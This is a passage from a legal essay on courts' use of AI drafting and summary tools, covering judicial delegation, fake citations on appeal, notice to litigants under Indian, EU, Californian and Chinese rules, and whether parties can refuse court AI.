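The order in which a judge works makes a large practical difference. A judge who writes a few lines on each issue before opening the draft has something to compare it with. Those lines also turn the draft into a response to instructions, much like the draft Milo wrote for Reynolds. Without them, the judge will tend to check the draft's reasoning for mistakes and may never consider an argument it leaves out.

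The duty to decide in person matters most in routine cases, where drafting tools promise to save the most time. In a court with hundreds of similar debt claims, a judge may approve 50 correct drafts in a row, and the 51st may involve a debtor who has already paid. The judge has the same duty in that case as in the first, but by then the habit of approving drafts is strong.

The Superior Court of Los Angeles has piloted Learned Hand, a tool that drafts rulings. Time saved is the easiest result to measure, but it doesn't distinguish judges who work efficiently from judges who have stopped deciding cases themselves. The court would learn more by recording each judge's provisional view before the draft appears, then counting how often judges change the draft's outcome and how often they change their own view after reading it. California's rule 10.430 binds court staff who use generative AI for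 any purpose, but it binds judges only when they use it for tasks other than deciding cases. A separate, advisory state standard covers judges' use of AI in deciding cases.

### What appeals and discipline can detect

All of these cases came to light because someone noticed false law or false facts in the text, not because anyone saw a judge fail to decide. A ruling in which AI chose the winner and cited only real cases, accurately, would have passed these checks. Opperman found no reported case from the four countries she examined in which a judge had delegated the outcome to AI. That is weak reassurance, because a judge who had done so would be unlikely to mention it in the judgment. The explanations from New Jersey and Mississippi became public only because a senator asked for them.

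Appeal courts rarely ask judges how they reached a decision. Before *Morgan* returned to the US Supreme Court in 1941, lawyers had questioned the Secretary of Agriculture at length about how he had considered the evidence. The Court held that this should never have happened, noting that nobody may question a judge that way. The rule prevents losing parties from putting the judge on trial, but it also hides whether a judge has delegated the decision. Opperman likewise thought it improper to discuss the errors privately with the acting judge, and left the acting judge's explanation to a professional body.

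An appeal court that finds invented authorities in a ruling must decide whether to let the ruling stand. In *Pooja Ramesh Singh*, the Supreme Court of India held that a ruling that relies on fake precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law", and that courts must set it aside even if the false material had only an indirect bearing on it. In California, a court abuses its discretion if it relies in material part on fictional cases, but Torres Campos still lost his appeal because his own lawyer had drafted the order and never objected to the citations. ABA Journal's *Appeals court upholds trial order citing fake cases* reports that the decision was unanimous. Mixon, a managing attorney at another division of the state's appeal court, argues in *The tipsy coachman needs a sober map* that California should reverse such rulings automatically, even if the false authority made no difference.

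The best argument for automatic reversal is that an appeal court cannot know what the judge would have decided without the false cases. The judge may have given a factor extra weight because a fake precedent appeared to require it. The California court suspected this had happened in the dispute over Kyra. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, which the California judges cite, a Georgia appeal court reversed a ruling because the fake cases prevented it from properly reviewing the reasoning.

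The strict rule is hard on parties who did nothing wrong. The bank in *Pooja Ramesh Singh* had not cited the false cases, but it lost an order it had obtained almost two years earlier and had to argue its application again. The Supreme Court limited the harm by asking the tribunal to decide within about two weeks. In *FJL*, starting again would have left the children's schooling uncertain mid-year.

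Opperman's approach seems better when the appeal court has all the papers and can apply the real law itself. It works less well when the result depends on witnesses the appeal judges have not heard, and the case should then go back to the lower court. California's rule on late objections is sensible for parties who had a fair chance to spot the error, since it stops them from keeping quiet until they see who has won. Applying it would be unfair when the invented case first appears in the judge's own ruling.

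None of these remedies gives judges much personal reason to be careful, so discipline has to provide one. *Pooja Ramesh Singh* calls reliance on fake precedents a serious lapse by a judge, but its only disciplinary instruction is for the Bar Council to draw up rules for lawyers. In South Africa, Opperman found a gap in the rules for acting judges. The usual response to misconduct is not to appoint the person again, which imposes no sanction and leaves nothing on the public record. Because acting judges remain enrolled as lawyers, she sent her judgment to the Legal Practice Council, which regulates the profession, for investigation. She considered the breach worse when a judge commits it, because no opponent is there to check the judge's citations.

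A disciplinary body, unlike an appeal court, can ask the judge what happened. It would get more reliable answers if courts kept the AI draft, the judge's instructions and the times at which the judge opened each document. Judges have good reason to fear such records, since a government or an angry litigant could use them to attack a decision. The Indian draft forbids any use of AI that may compromise the confidentiality of deliberations, which a leaked log of the judge's prompts could do. A court could seal the records and open them only to the disciplinary body after a specific complaint. But people can make such a complaint only if they see a sign that something went wrong, and a fluent ruling with accurate citations may not show one.

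## Telling litigants when a court uses AI

The bakery owner can object to a court's AI only after learning that the court used it. If an AI summary of the file left out the owner's maintenance log, the ruling will not mention the log, and the owner will probably assume the judge found it unconvincing. An owner who knew about the summary could ask the judge to read the log itself.

Without notice that AI was used, people have to guess from the style of the writing. *Tribunal orders HMRC to disclose whether it used AI in R&D claims* (Craggs, 2025) describes a Mr Elsbury, who suspected AI because the British tax authority, HMRC, was rejecting claims for research tax credits in oddly uniform letters. In December 2023 he asked HMRC about this under freedom of information law. HMRC would neither confirm nor deny using AI, and a tribunal did not order it to answer until 2025. That law does not cover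 judges, so a litigant could not use it to ask how a judge prepared a ruling.

Courts can give general notice through a public register or policy that lists the tools they use. They can also give case notice by telling the parties that the court used a tool in their dispute. They can go further and give the parties access to the output, meaning the summary, transcript or score itself. In the oven case, the owner would learn from a register that judges there use a summary tool, and from case notice that this judge had used it. But the owner would have to see the summary to find out that the log was missing.

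### A score without its workings

Eric Loomis, a defendant in Wisconsin, was notified that a risk-scoring tool had been used in his case and could see its output, but he could not find out how the tool had produced it. He had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool, which rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The judge nevertheless cited them, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, when he ruled out probation. Loomis received six years in prison and five under supervision.

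The company that made COMPAS kept its method secret. An expert testified that the judge did not know whether the tool had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. Loomis argued that this violated his right to be sentenced on accurate information.

That right includes a chance to check the sentencing report. The opinion in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, reproduced by FindLaw, discusses *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), in which a judge imposed a death sentence based partly on information the defence had never seen. The US Supreme Court's lead opinion found this unconstitutional because the defendant had "no opportunity to deny or explain" the information. A later Wisconsin case added that nobody is better placed than the defendant to correct mistakes in such a report.

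In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld Loomis's sentence. Loomis had seen the same scores as the sentencing judge. He could check the answers and criminal history behind them, and argue that the scores were wrong about him. The court did not think he also needed to see the formula.

The court did set conditions on the use of risk scores. A score may not determine whether an offender goes to prison, how severe the sentence is, or whether the offender can live safely in the community under supervision. The judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. As ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016) reports, the scores must also carry warnings to the judge that the method is secret, that nobody had yet validated the tool for Wisconsin's population, and that some studies had raised concerns about racial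 bias.

The warnings are useful, but they do not let anyone test the score. A judge can also easily meet the requirement for independent reasons after deciding on the sentence. Loomis's judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and a defendant has almost no way to disprove such a claim.

*Loomis* does not clearly give civil litigants a right to see an AI summary. A risk score adds new information about a person, but a summary restates papers the parties already have. The argument from *Gardner* is much stronger if the AI adds something from outside the file, such as an online claim that the oven's manufacturer had recalled the model. The parties should then see that claim and have a chance to answer it, whether it came from software or a person.

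### A judge who explained his use of AI

In August 2025 a British tax judge, Christopher McNall, disclosed that he had used AI in the First-tier Tribunal case *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025). Irish Legal News' *UK tribunal judge uses AI to draft ruling* says this appears to be the first published British decision of its kind. The case concerned tax on offshore trusts, with about £15 million at stake, but McNall had to decide only which documents HMRC must hand over.

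He wrote that he had used AI mainly to summarise the documents, treating the summaries as a first draft and satisfying himself that they were accurate. He had not used it for legal research. The tool was a private version of Microsoft's Copilot Chat provided to judges. He thought the application suited AI because both sides had argued it entirely in writing and he did not have to decide whether anyone was telling the truth. He also stated that the judgment applied was entirely his own.

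This is a good model for case notice. In less than a page, McNall named the tool and the task it did, identified a task it did not do, and described how its work was checked. If he had said only that he used AI, the parties would have been left wondering whether it had decided the case. He also listed the five written submissions he had considered, so each side could check whether he had missed an argument.

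But the notice came with the decision, too late for anyone to object or ask to see the summaries. The parties had 56 days to seek permission to appeal, but they would have needed to find an error in the decision itself. McNall also said that judges are not generally obliged to describe their preparatory work. As long as disclosure remains voluntary, a litigant cannot tell from another judge's silence whether that judge used AI.

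### Notices and registers in India

Regulation 43(1) of the Supreme Court of India's draft would make case notice compulsory. Courts would have to tell the parties "in a timely and accessible manner" when an AI tool materially assists with case management, document analysis or judicial administration in a way that may affect their proceedings. A summary of the oven file would count as document analysis, and software that moved the case down the list would count as case management. The draft does not define "timely", but for a summary it should mean before the judge decides.

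Regulation 43(2) applies this duty to every use of AI that the draft permits, from legal research to text-to-speech and the automatic production of summonses. Read literally, it could require a notice almost every time a court uses AI. The better reading is that the conditions in regulation 43(1) still apply, so a court would have to mention a research tool that materially assisted in the case but not software that fills in the parties' names on a summons.

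Regulation 43(3) makes this harder to sustain. Besides the lawyer's certificate, it requires courts to declare "any Court-initiated AI use in any Court process" on a set form, with no exception for minor uses. It does not specify who receives the declaration or when. If every file lists a dozen routine tools, the parties are likely to overlook the one that matters.

To give general notice, regulation 37 would require each court to keep an AI register. It would list the approved systems with their purposes and suppliers, the results of assessments and audits, and any recorded incidents. If the register showed, for example, that the court's transcription tool had dropped words in other cases, the owner's lawyer would know to check the transcript of the engineer's evidence against the recording.

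The public might not see all of this, because the draft makes online publication subject to data protection, confidentiality and cyber security. The register also covers only approved systems, so it would not show that a judge had pasted a case file into a consumer chatbot. High Courts, tribunals and commissions would have to publish annual reports on the systems they use and what has gone wrong with them.

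The draft offers much less on access to outputs. Regulation 7 requires an AI system's workings to be explainable to the parties "where appropriate", but no provision lets a party demand the summary the judge read.

### Europe's duty to inform and explain

Article 26(11) of the EU's AI Act also requires case notice. Anyone who uses a high-risk system listed in Annex III to make or help make decisions about people must tell those people that it is being used. The duty applies only to notifying natural persons, so a court would have to inform the bakery owner but not necessarily the supplier if it is a company.

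Article 86 adds a right to an explanation after the decision. People have this right when a decision based on the system's output has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask for a clear account of the AI's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision, but Article 86 does not entitle them to the output itself. A reasoned judgment should already contain the main elements, so litigants would mostly gain the account of the AI's role.

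Both articles apply only to high-risk systems, so neither requires a court to notify the parties or give them an explanation when it uses a summary tool covered by the exemption for preparatory tasks. A judge could also avoid article 86 by saying the decision was based on the file, not the summary. Article 86 also allows exceptions in EU or national law, and governments may well use them to protect judges' deliberations.

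Article 26(11) starts to apply in December 2027 with the other high-risk duties. Article 86 relies on the same high-risk classification, so it will probably be of little use to litigants before then.

### What California requires

California's courts have to tell the public far less. Rule 10.430, printed in the Judicial Council of California's *Amendment to the California Rules of Court* (2025), requires every court that does not ban generative AI to adopt a policy on it. The policy has to require disclosure only when the final version of something the court provides to the public "consists entirely of generative AI outputs". The disclosure must name the system and describe how the court used it. This requirement covers a court chatbot but not a leaflet written by AI and edited by a clerk.

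A separate advisory standard, 10.80, covers judges deciding cases. It says only that they should consider whether to disclose AI use in content for the public. A judge who briefly considers disclosure and decides against it has followed the standard.

An earlier version of the rule would have required disclosure when AI wrote a "substantial portion" of the final work. A report attached to the Judicial Council of California's *Minutes of Open Meeting* (2025) explains why the task force behind the rule narrowed it. Some commenters on the draft wanted courts to disclose any use of AI, while others wanted disclosure to be optional. Many asked what "substantial" meant, and one asked whether it referred to a percentage of the text or could include a short but important passage.

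The task force thought it was too early to define the term, because courts were only starting to find uses for AI. It also worried that a broad duty to disclose would cause unjustified mistrust, since readers might take a label to mean no human had been involved. Staff might then avoid harmless tools, such as AI search in a trusted legal database. The task force left judges' own work to the state's judicial ethics rules and planned to revisit disclosure once it knew more.

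Its concern about mistrust makes sense for leaflets and search tools. It is less convincing for rulings, because a judge can explain the use of AI, as McNall did. The word "entirely" also makes the duty easy to avoid, since a person only has to edit the text. The task force acknowledged that courts may struggle to tell which rule applies when a staff attorney uses AI to write part of a judge's decision.

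New York's courts adopted an interim AI policy in October 2025. The *Annual Report to the Chief Judge and Chief Administrative Judge* (2025), by the courts' Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence, summarizes the policy. The summary covers training, checking and approved tools, but mentions no duty to tell the parties when a court uses AI. It names two of the approved tools, ChatGPT and Copilot Chat, which gives the public some general notice.

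### What litigants in Los Angeles learn

The Superior Court of Los Angeles is piloting the drafting tool Learned Hand but tells litigants very little about its use in their own cases. *California judges are testing a new AI clerk*, a May 2026 report by the news organisation CalMatters published by LAist, found that policies at that court and its neighbour in Riverside County require disclosure only when AI has written an entire document. Both courts refused to say whether plaintiffs knew about the testing. A blog has claimed that lawyers in Los Angeles must consent to the tool, but CalMatters mentions no such requirement.

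The court's statements leave it unclear whether the tool has been used on live cases. A spokesperson said the court tests it on motions that judges have already decided, although the contract allows tests on live ones. But the court's executive officer, David Slayton, said six judges and their research attorneys were mainly using it to do research, summarize motions and help draft tentative rulings, which sounds like current work. KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026), which relies on the Los Angeles Times, had also described judges as already using the tool for summaries and tentative rulings.

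In June the court's top civil judge, Lawrence Riff, explained the pilot on a podcast, according to Daily Journal's *LA Superior Court judges are testing AI. What does that mean?* (2026). The podcast gave general notice, mostly to people who follow legal news. It leaves open whether the public will know when a judge has used AI in a ruling, a question that *Artificial Justice?* (Zavala, 2026) raised in a local voters' newsletter.

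Judges in California often publish a tentative ruling before the hearing. This gives the parties some protection, because a lawyer can challenge a mistake in the ruling without knowing that AI wrote the first draft. The lawyer would still not see the summary or research memo behind the ruling.

### Whether AI drafts are confidential

Judges have long kept their preparatory work private. A party cannot normally demand a law clerk's memorandum or an early draft, because judges need to be free to try out an argument and abandon it without defending it later. If AI is another assistant, its drafts and summaries deserve the same protection. The Los Angeles court encourages this comparison by evaluating Learned Hand against the standards it applies to law clerks and research attorneys.

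The argument is persuasive for prompts and drafts. Suppose the judge in the oven case asks an AI system for the best argument on each side. The losing party would be tempted to quote the answer that favoured it as evidence that the judge had wavered. Judges who feared this might stop testing their views, or might test them on a private account that the court cannot monitor.

A vendor's system still differs from a clerk in ways that matter to litigants. A clerk usually works closely with one judge, who learns the clerk's weaknesses, while a flaw in a vendor's system can affect every court that uses it. People generally know that judges have clerks, and ethics rules keep clerks off cases in which they have a personal interest. Learned Hand uses models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and someone suing one of those companies would reasonably want to know whether its product had helped draft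 the ruling.

Learned Hand's founder, Shlomo Klapper, told CalMatters that his system may be biased, but that people can test it for bias, which he considers an advantage over humans. This argument favors disclosure, because litigants benefit from such tests only if they know which system the judge used and can read the results. At the time, the company had not published any results.

Defenders of confidentiality can reply that if the published reasons are sound, it hardly matters how the judge arrived at them. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (Linna and Linna, 2025) sets a more demanding standard, under which the parties must be able to scrutinise every step of a decision through the appeal courts. Published reasons meet that standard when the mistake appears in them, but they do not help the bakery owner, whose maintenance log never came to the judge's attention.

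The need to keep a judge's deliberations confidential is a poor reason to withhold the name of an AI product. A court can disclose which tool it used, for what task, and how it checked the output without revealing those deliberations. It should also give the parties any transcript, translation or score that the judge relies on, because these serve as evidence.

Summaries of the parties' arguments are harder to classify. Courts could send them to both sides before the judge decides and invite corrections. A neutral summary reveals nothing about the judge's views, and the owner would notice at once that the log was missing from it. The parties might argue over the wording, so courts would need to set a short deadline and a page limit.

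### When the court fails to give notice

Regulation 52 of the Indian draft would allow a party harmed by a prohibited use of AI to apply to the court that used the system. The court would have to hear the parties and could then make any order it thought fit. But failure to give notice under regulation 43 is not itself on the list of prohibited uses.

The owner might get around this through regulation 20(1)(e), which bans any "undisclosed, opaque, or unexplainable" AI system in a process that may materially affect a party's rights. The draft leaves the meaning of "undisclosed" unclear. If it means that the court did not tell the parties, a secret summary of the oven file could be prohibited. If it means only that the court left the system out of its register, a listed tool would not count as undisclosed. In either case, the owner would have to show harm and complain to the same court that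 had failed to give notice.

Regulation 53 preserves any remedy that other laws provide, such as an appeal. High Courts could also set up procedures for other complaints about AI, but they would not have to.

The EU's AI Act lets people complain to the authorities that supervise AI products, but those authorities may not interfere with courts acting in their judicial role. A litigant would have to appeal under national rules to get a new decision. In California, a judge who says nothing about using AI to decide a case has not breached rule 10.430 or the advisory standard, so the litigant would need another ground of appeal.

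Ordinary appeals place a heavy burden on a litigant who was not told that the court used AI. In Wisconsin, for example, a defendant who claims that a judge relied on an improper factor at sentencing must prove it by clear and convincing evidence. Few litigants could prove that a judge relied on an AI summary they have never seen.

When a court fails to give a required notice, giving the party the output and a short time to respond would be fairer. If the owner could point to the missing log and explain why it might change the result, a judge should reconsider that issue. If the summary was accurate, the ruling should stand, since a new hearing would punish the supplier for the court's mistake. Someone must still discover the omission. The yearly audits in the Indian draft could catch it by comparing each tool's usage records with the notices in the case files.

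## The right to refuse the use of AI by a court

Suppose the court tells the bakery owner in good time that the judge will work from an AI summary of the file, and the owner would prefer the judge to read the papers unaided. The owner can ask for this, but the EU's AI Act, California's rule 10.430 and the Indian draft give no right to insist on it. China's Opinions and a 2018 European charter appear to give such a right, though both are narrower than they first look. European data protection law is binding, but it covers few of the ways judges now use AI.

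### "All users" in China

In the English translation by the Supreme People's Court, principle 5 of the Opinions gives "all users" the right to decide whether to use judicial AI and to end their "interface" with it. An English reader could easily assume that "all users" includes a litigant whose judge uses AI.

The Chinese text makes that less likely. It gives the right to 各类用户, "users of all kinds", who may leave the interaction (交互) at any time (最高人民法院, 2022). The usual legal word for a litigant, 当事人, does not appear in the Opinions. Litigants who ask a court chatbot about filing fees can stop the interaction, but they have no interaction to leave when their judge reads an AI summary.

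The best argument for a wider reading is that principle 4 uses the same phrase for the people whom court AI should serve on equal terms, including those who need help to take part in a case. Users must therefore include some members of the public as well as judges and clerks. But a litigant isn't necessarily a user of every tool that handles their file. The more natural reading is that the right belongs to whoever operates the tool, so the judge may decline the summary and the bakery owner may decline the chatbot.

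*司法领域智能体技术应用指南* (孟 and 刘, 2026) mostly supports this reading. Shenzhen's intermediate court and three research institutions produced the guide for judges and developers working with AI agents. It adapts a phrase from principle 5 about the user's power to decide, changing "user" to "judge", and gives litigants no right to refuse. One passage does count litigants among an agent's users, though, when it warns that users may try to manipulate the agent through the papers they file. A guide for judges cannot settle what a national policy means for litigants, but it shows how a court with several years' experience of these tools understands the idea.

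China relies mainly on its ban on AI judgments to keep judges in charge, and the top court's president warned in March 2026 that relying on algorithms could compromise fairness, according to Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026). The right in principle 5 is harder to enforce. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice finds no dedicated Chinese legislation on the subject, and the Opinions give users no procedure to follow if a court ignores their choice. They also do not require courts to count how often people decline a tool, so they provide no way to tell whether anyone uses the right.

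### The right to object in the European charter

The clearest right to refuse is in the 2018 ethical charter on AI in judicial systems by CEPEJ, the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the EU. Under the passage quoted in Gascón Inchausti's *Regulating the Use of AI in Civil Proceedings* (2025), users must be told of any AI processing of their case before or during a judicial process and "have the right to object", so that a court can hear the case directly. That court must meet the fair trial standard in article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

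CEPEJ again uses the word "user", which its official summary of the charter also applies to judges (CEPEJ, 2018). In this passage, however, the user has a case for a court to hear, so the right must belong to a party.

The effect of an objection is less clear. If an automated scheme has proposed a settlement, a party who objects gets a judge. But the bakery owner already has a judge, and a court could argue that a judge who reads an AI summary still hears the case directly. The wording better supports the owner, because it covers AI used during a judicial process, and "directly" would add little if the judge could rely on a summary instead of the papers. But the drafters wrote four years before ChatGPT and probably had automated dispute resolution in mind.

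The charter is guidance for governments, courts and companies, so a litigant can cite it but cannot enforce it as law. Even CEPEJ's summary omits the right to object and mentions only information about the options, legal advice and recourse to a court.

CEPEJ's later *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025) recommend that judges keep the right to opt out of AI suggestions. They do not repeat the parties' right to object, although they require courts to respect the charter's principles. Parties do have a right to know which parts of a decision were made with AI assistance, and courts should guarantee them access to a human judge and human review of AI-assisted decisions. The guidelines also recommend that procedural law determine in advance when a court uses AI, so that judges need not switch it on. Such advance rules are hard to reconcile with allowing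 parties or judges to object in individual cases.

CEPEJ's *Assessment Tool for the Operationalisation of the European Ethical Charter* (2025), a checklist for officials who buy or build court AI, lists "forced use of AI" as a risk, caused partly by an opt-out that is missing or hard to reach. It includes a question about whether a human alternative exists, but only for four of its nine areas of use. These four include decision support and online dispute resolution, but not transcription or document review. The checklist may lead a court to build an opt-out, but it doesn't give litigants a right to one.

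A binding judgment on court technology, *Xavier Lucas v. France* (2022), goes a little further. In that case, which Gascón Inchausti discusses, a French appeal court rejected a filing because it was not submitted through a compulsory online platform. The European Court of Human Rights found that this breached the right of access to a court, because the French judges had disregarded the practical obstacles the applicant faced in using the platform. A litigant who cannot use a court's AI intake system could make a similar argument. The judgment would be much less help to someone who could use the system but preferred not to.

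### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which is binding law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. A court judgment plainly has legal effects, but the word "solely" may keep Article 22 from applying. Gascón Inchausti finds it hard to imagine a court presenting a judgment as the work of AI alone, even where the judge's involvement is more formal than real. He also considers it unclear whether Article 22 applies directly to civil justice.

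A case about credit scores has made this requirement easier to meet. A lender rejected a woman's loan application after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, the company explained its method only in outline and argued that the lender had made the decision.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal. The judges were worried that counting only the lender's final step would leave a gap in protection. The woman refused a loan could not get an explanation from the lender, which did not know how the score worked, and SCHUFA, the agency that calculated it, would have no duty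 to give her one.

The same reasoning could apply to a court tool that estimates compensation after a traffic accident. If judges adopt its figure in nearly every case, an injured driver can argue that the tool has made the decision and the judge has only signed it. The argument is weaker for the summary in the oven case, because a summary does not propose a result. The argument also extends to courts a ruling about two private companies. The driver would need to show how often judges follow the tool, and probably only the court would have those figures.

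The Court of Justice also treated article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person never objects. The prohibition has exceptions for contracts that require an automated decision, for explicit consent, and for decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. A parliament could use the last exception to automate simple debt orders, for example, and a debtor would then have to rely on the safeguards in that law.

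Article 22 protects only individuals, and only where the decision relies on processing personal data. In the oven case, if the supplier is a company, the bakery owner might have a right that the supplier lacks. Criminal cases largely fall under a separate directive, which prohibits purely automated decisions with adverse legal effects unless the law authorises them and provides at least a right to human intervention.

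The GDPR applies to courts, but data protection authorities may not supervise them when they act in their judicial capacity. The Court of Justice reads that phrase broadly. In 2022 it held that a Dutch court was acting in its judicial capacity when it gave journalists temporary access to case documents, so a judge's use of a summary tool would almost certainly qualify. A litigant would therefore usually have to raise a GDPR objection with the judge or on appeal. National law can also restrict article 22 to protect judicial independence and court proceedings.

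Gascón Inchausti cites a French law that bars courts from basing any decision that assesses a person's conduct on automated processing meant to evaluate aspects of their personality. Because the ban is not limited to decisions based "solely" on such processing, a judge cannot escape it by adding a human signature. However, it covers only tools that evaluate personality, so it would not apply to a summary of an oven dispute.

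The United Kingdom kept article 22 when it left the EU but replaced it with new rules in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. These treat a decision as solely automated if no person is meaningfully involved in it, so a quick signature should not be enough to avoid them. But the Act keeps the general restriction only for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as information about health or religion. Organisations may automate other significant decisions if they inform the people affected and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. For most decisions, people in Britain can therefore challenge automation only after the decision is made.

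### India's silence and some newer proposals

The draft from the Supreme Court of India contains no opt-out. A judge could still agree to an owner's objection, since the draft does not oblige judges to use a particular tool. But the judge might then have to give the written reasons that the draft requires for restricting AI, which would not be needed if the judge ignored the objection.

However, regulation 42 of the draft would make an opt-out easier to provide. It would require every High Court to have a fall-back plan for keeping essential work going, by manual or other means, when an AI tool fails, and to test the plan periodically. A court that can manage without a tool during a breakdown can also manage without it for litigants who object, provided there are not too many of them. A High Court's AI committee could perhaps introduce an opt-out itself, because the draft lets these committees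 issue extra directions for local needs if the directions are consistent with the national minimum standards.

Some newer proposals come closer to an opt-out but would not let litigants veto a judge's AI tools. The European Law Institute, an association of lawyers and scholars, recommends a human alternative for people exercising their rights against automated decisions, as Gascón Inchausti reports. In New York, a bill introduced in September 2025 would create disclosure and consent procedures for generative AI in civil and criminal cases, according to BillTrack50's *NY A09097* (2025). Its title refers to disclosure to clients, defendants and the court, so the bill appears to cover lawyers' use of AI rather than judges'.

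Gascón Inchausti doubts that a general right to refuse is justified. He says it could be a "torpedo in the waterline" for AI in civil courts and would limit the right to the decisions that most affect litigants' legal position. That seems broadly right, but courts would still have to decide which tools have such an effect.

### Which tools a litigant could refuse

In the oven case, the owner has little reason to refuse software that finds a free courtroom. Refusing automated transcription would not guarantee an accurate record, because human typists also make mistakes. As long as the court keeps the recording, a right to have errors corrected protects the owner better than a right to refuse. Machine translation deserves more caution, because a judge who does not speak the engineer's language cannot notice a mistake. A witness whose language the software translates poorly should be able to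 ask for a human interpreter.

A summary does affect the owner's legal position if the judge reads it in place of the file. Here too, the owner could accept the summary and correct visible errors, such as the omission of a maintenance log. But a summary can list every document and still give three sentences to the supplier's best point and one to the owner's. An owner who worries about emphasis has a better reason to refuse the summary altogether. The owner also has a better reason to refuse a tool that recommends a winner, because the judge will have seen the recommendation before the owner can respond.

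Legal research is the hardest use to include in a right to refuse, because a judge can hardly avoid the AI in ordinary research tools. A workable rule would let parties refuse tools that summarise or assess their evidence or propose a result. They could not refuse AI used for research, but the judge would still have a duty to check sources.

The CEPEJ guidelines sort cases by subject instead. In cases that involve children, fundamental rights or the loss of liberty, they limit generative AI to technical support. They recommend trying more advanced tools in cases such as small claims and payment orders, where all the evidence is in documents. This approach protects people who would never think to object, including many without a lawyer. It does not help someone whose small claim depends on an unusual fact, but an opt-out could.

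### When to object, and for whom

Parties should have to object after they learn which tool the court plans to use but before the judge sees its output. An earlier deadline would make them guess which tool they were refusing, and a later one would let them wait to see whether the draft favoured them. China's right to leave "at any time" suits a chatbot, because closing the conversation costs nobody else anything, but a party to a lawsuit could use the same right to discard an unfavourable draft and try again.

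The deadline needs an exception for new uses. If the owner accepts a summary tool in March and in May the court adds a feature that recommends outcomes, the owner should get another chance to object.

One party's refusal usually affects the other as well. If a judge read the owner's 40 pages in full but only an AI summary of the supplier's 200, the supplier could fairly complain that its evidence had received less attention. For tools that assess the merits, requiring both parties to object would leave the right with no effect whenever they disagreed. One objection should therefore stop the tool's use for both parties. The drawback is that one party's objection can deny the other a faster decision.

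With some tools, one person can refuse without changing the procedure for everyone else. A witness can have a human interpreter while the other witnesses use software. In a class action with 3,000 members, the court could hear one objector's claim separately, if it can be decided on its own, so that the objection does not set the procedure for the other members.

### A tenancy dispute

In an example with invented numbers, a court decides tenancy disputes in 4 weeks if the judge uses an AI tool to summarise the file and draft the ruling, and in 16 weeks otherwise. Either party can refuse the tool, and the judge then cannot use it.

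Suppose a landlord wants to evict a tenant who has stopped paying rent of £200 a week, and the tenant can stay another 12 weeks by refusing the court's AI tool. If the tenant pays nothing and the landlord never recovers the debt, refusing saves the tenant £2,400. The tenant would have a reason to refuse even if they thought the tool was more accurate than the judge.

The same tenant may also have a good objection. Perhaps they paid some of the rent in cash and have handwritten receipts that the software reads badly. The judge cannot easily tell which motive matters more, and a hearing on the question would cause more delay. A simpler approach is to reduce the gain from delay by requiring the tenant to pay the rent as it falls due during the extra weeks. A tenant who still refuses the use of AI on those terms is more likely to be worried about the receipts, although some will just want more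 time to find a new home.

A tenant who cannot afford the rent cannot make the payment required to refuse the tool. The court could waive the payment if the tenant identifies a specific problem, such as one with the receipts. A better option is for the judge to read the receipts personally and use the tool for everything else, which might take only a few extra days.

Now suppose the tenant has moved out and is suing to recover a £1,200 deposit. This time the landlord holds the money and gains from delay. If the landlord refuses the tool, the tenant waits 16 weeks, even if they would have accepted an AI summary. The court could order the landlord to pay the deposit into court, or to pay interest that covers the tenant's loss.

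Refusing the tool is expensive if the tenant is the one who distrusts it. If being without the £1,200 deposit costs them £30 a week in borrowing and storage, waiting 16 weeks for a decision without AI instead of 4 weeks with it costs an extra £360, or 30% of the deposit. If they will get either the whole deposit or nothing, refusal pays only if they think it raises their chance of winning by more than 30 percentage points. Hardly anyone could believe that avoiding an ordinary AI summary would make that much difference. If a decision without AI took 6 weeks, the extra cost would be £60, and an improvement of just over 5 points would be enough.

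The tenant therefore has a real choice only if the two procedures take about the same time, or if the court makes up for the difference. A long delay attracts parties who gain from waiting and deters those who have a genuine objection but need a decision soon.

The court itself may also cause much of the delay. Suppose reading a file and writing the ruling without AI takes a judge three extra hours, and the court handles 100 of these cases a month. If five parties refuse, the judges need 15 more hours, or about two working days. The court could absorb that and let the five cases keep their place in the queue. If 60 parties refuse, the judges need 180 more hours, which is more than one judge's working month, and everyone will wait longer unless the court hires someone. The extra three hours per case would not explain a separate 16-week queue for the five objectors, which would be the court's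 choice.

A fee for refusing would discourage some tactical objections, but a landlord with 50 flats would hardly notice it, while a tenant might be unable to afford it. The court would do better to let parties refuse for free and award costs afterwards against a party who clearly refused to cause delay.

### Checking that the judge complied

If the owner refuses the summary and then loses, the ruling may not show whether the judge respected the refusal. A lawsuit against the judge is unlikely to help. In August 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery, a federal court in Nevada held that judicial immunity barred a claim that a state judge had delegated her ruling to AI. This immunity exists so that judges can decide cases without fear that the losing side will sue them. An opt-out therefore has to work without such lawsuits.

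When the court provides the AI tool, the simplest way to enforce a refusal is to block the tool's access to the case file. The Shenzhen guide calls for agents to receive permission case by case and for the system to log everything they do. These controls are meant for security, but they would also let a clerk switch the tool off for one dispute and check the log afterwards. The clerk could then certify to both parties that the tool had never opened the file, without revealing anything about the judge's thinking.

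Such a log cannot show whether the judge used a private account on a home computer. The judge could state in the ruling that no AI tool had summarised the evidence. That statement would not be proof, but if it were false, the case for discipline would be much clearer than if the judge had said nothing.

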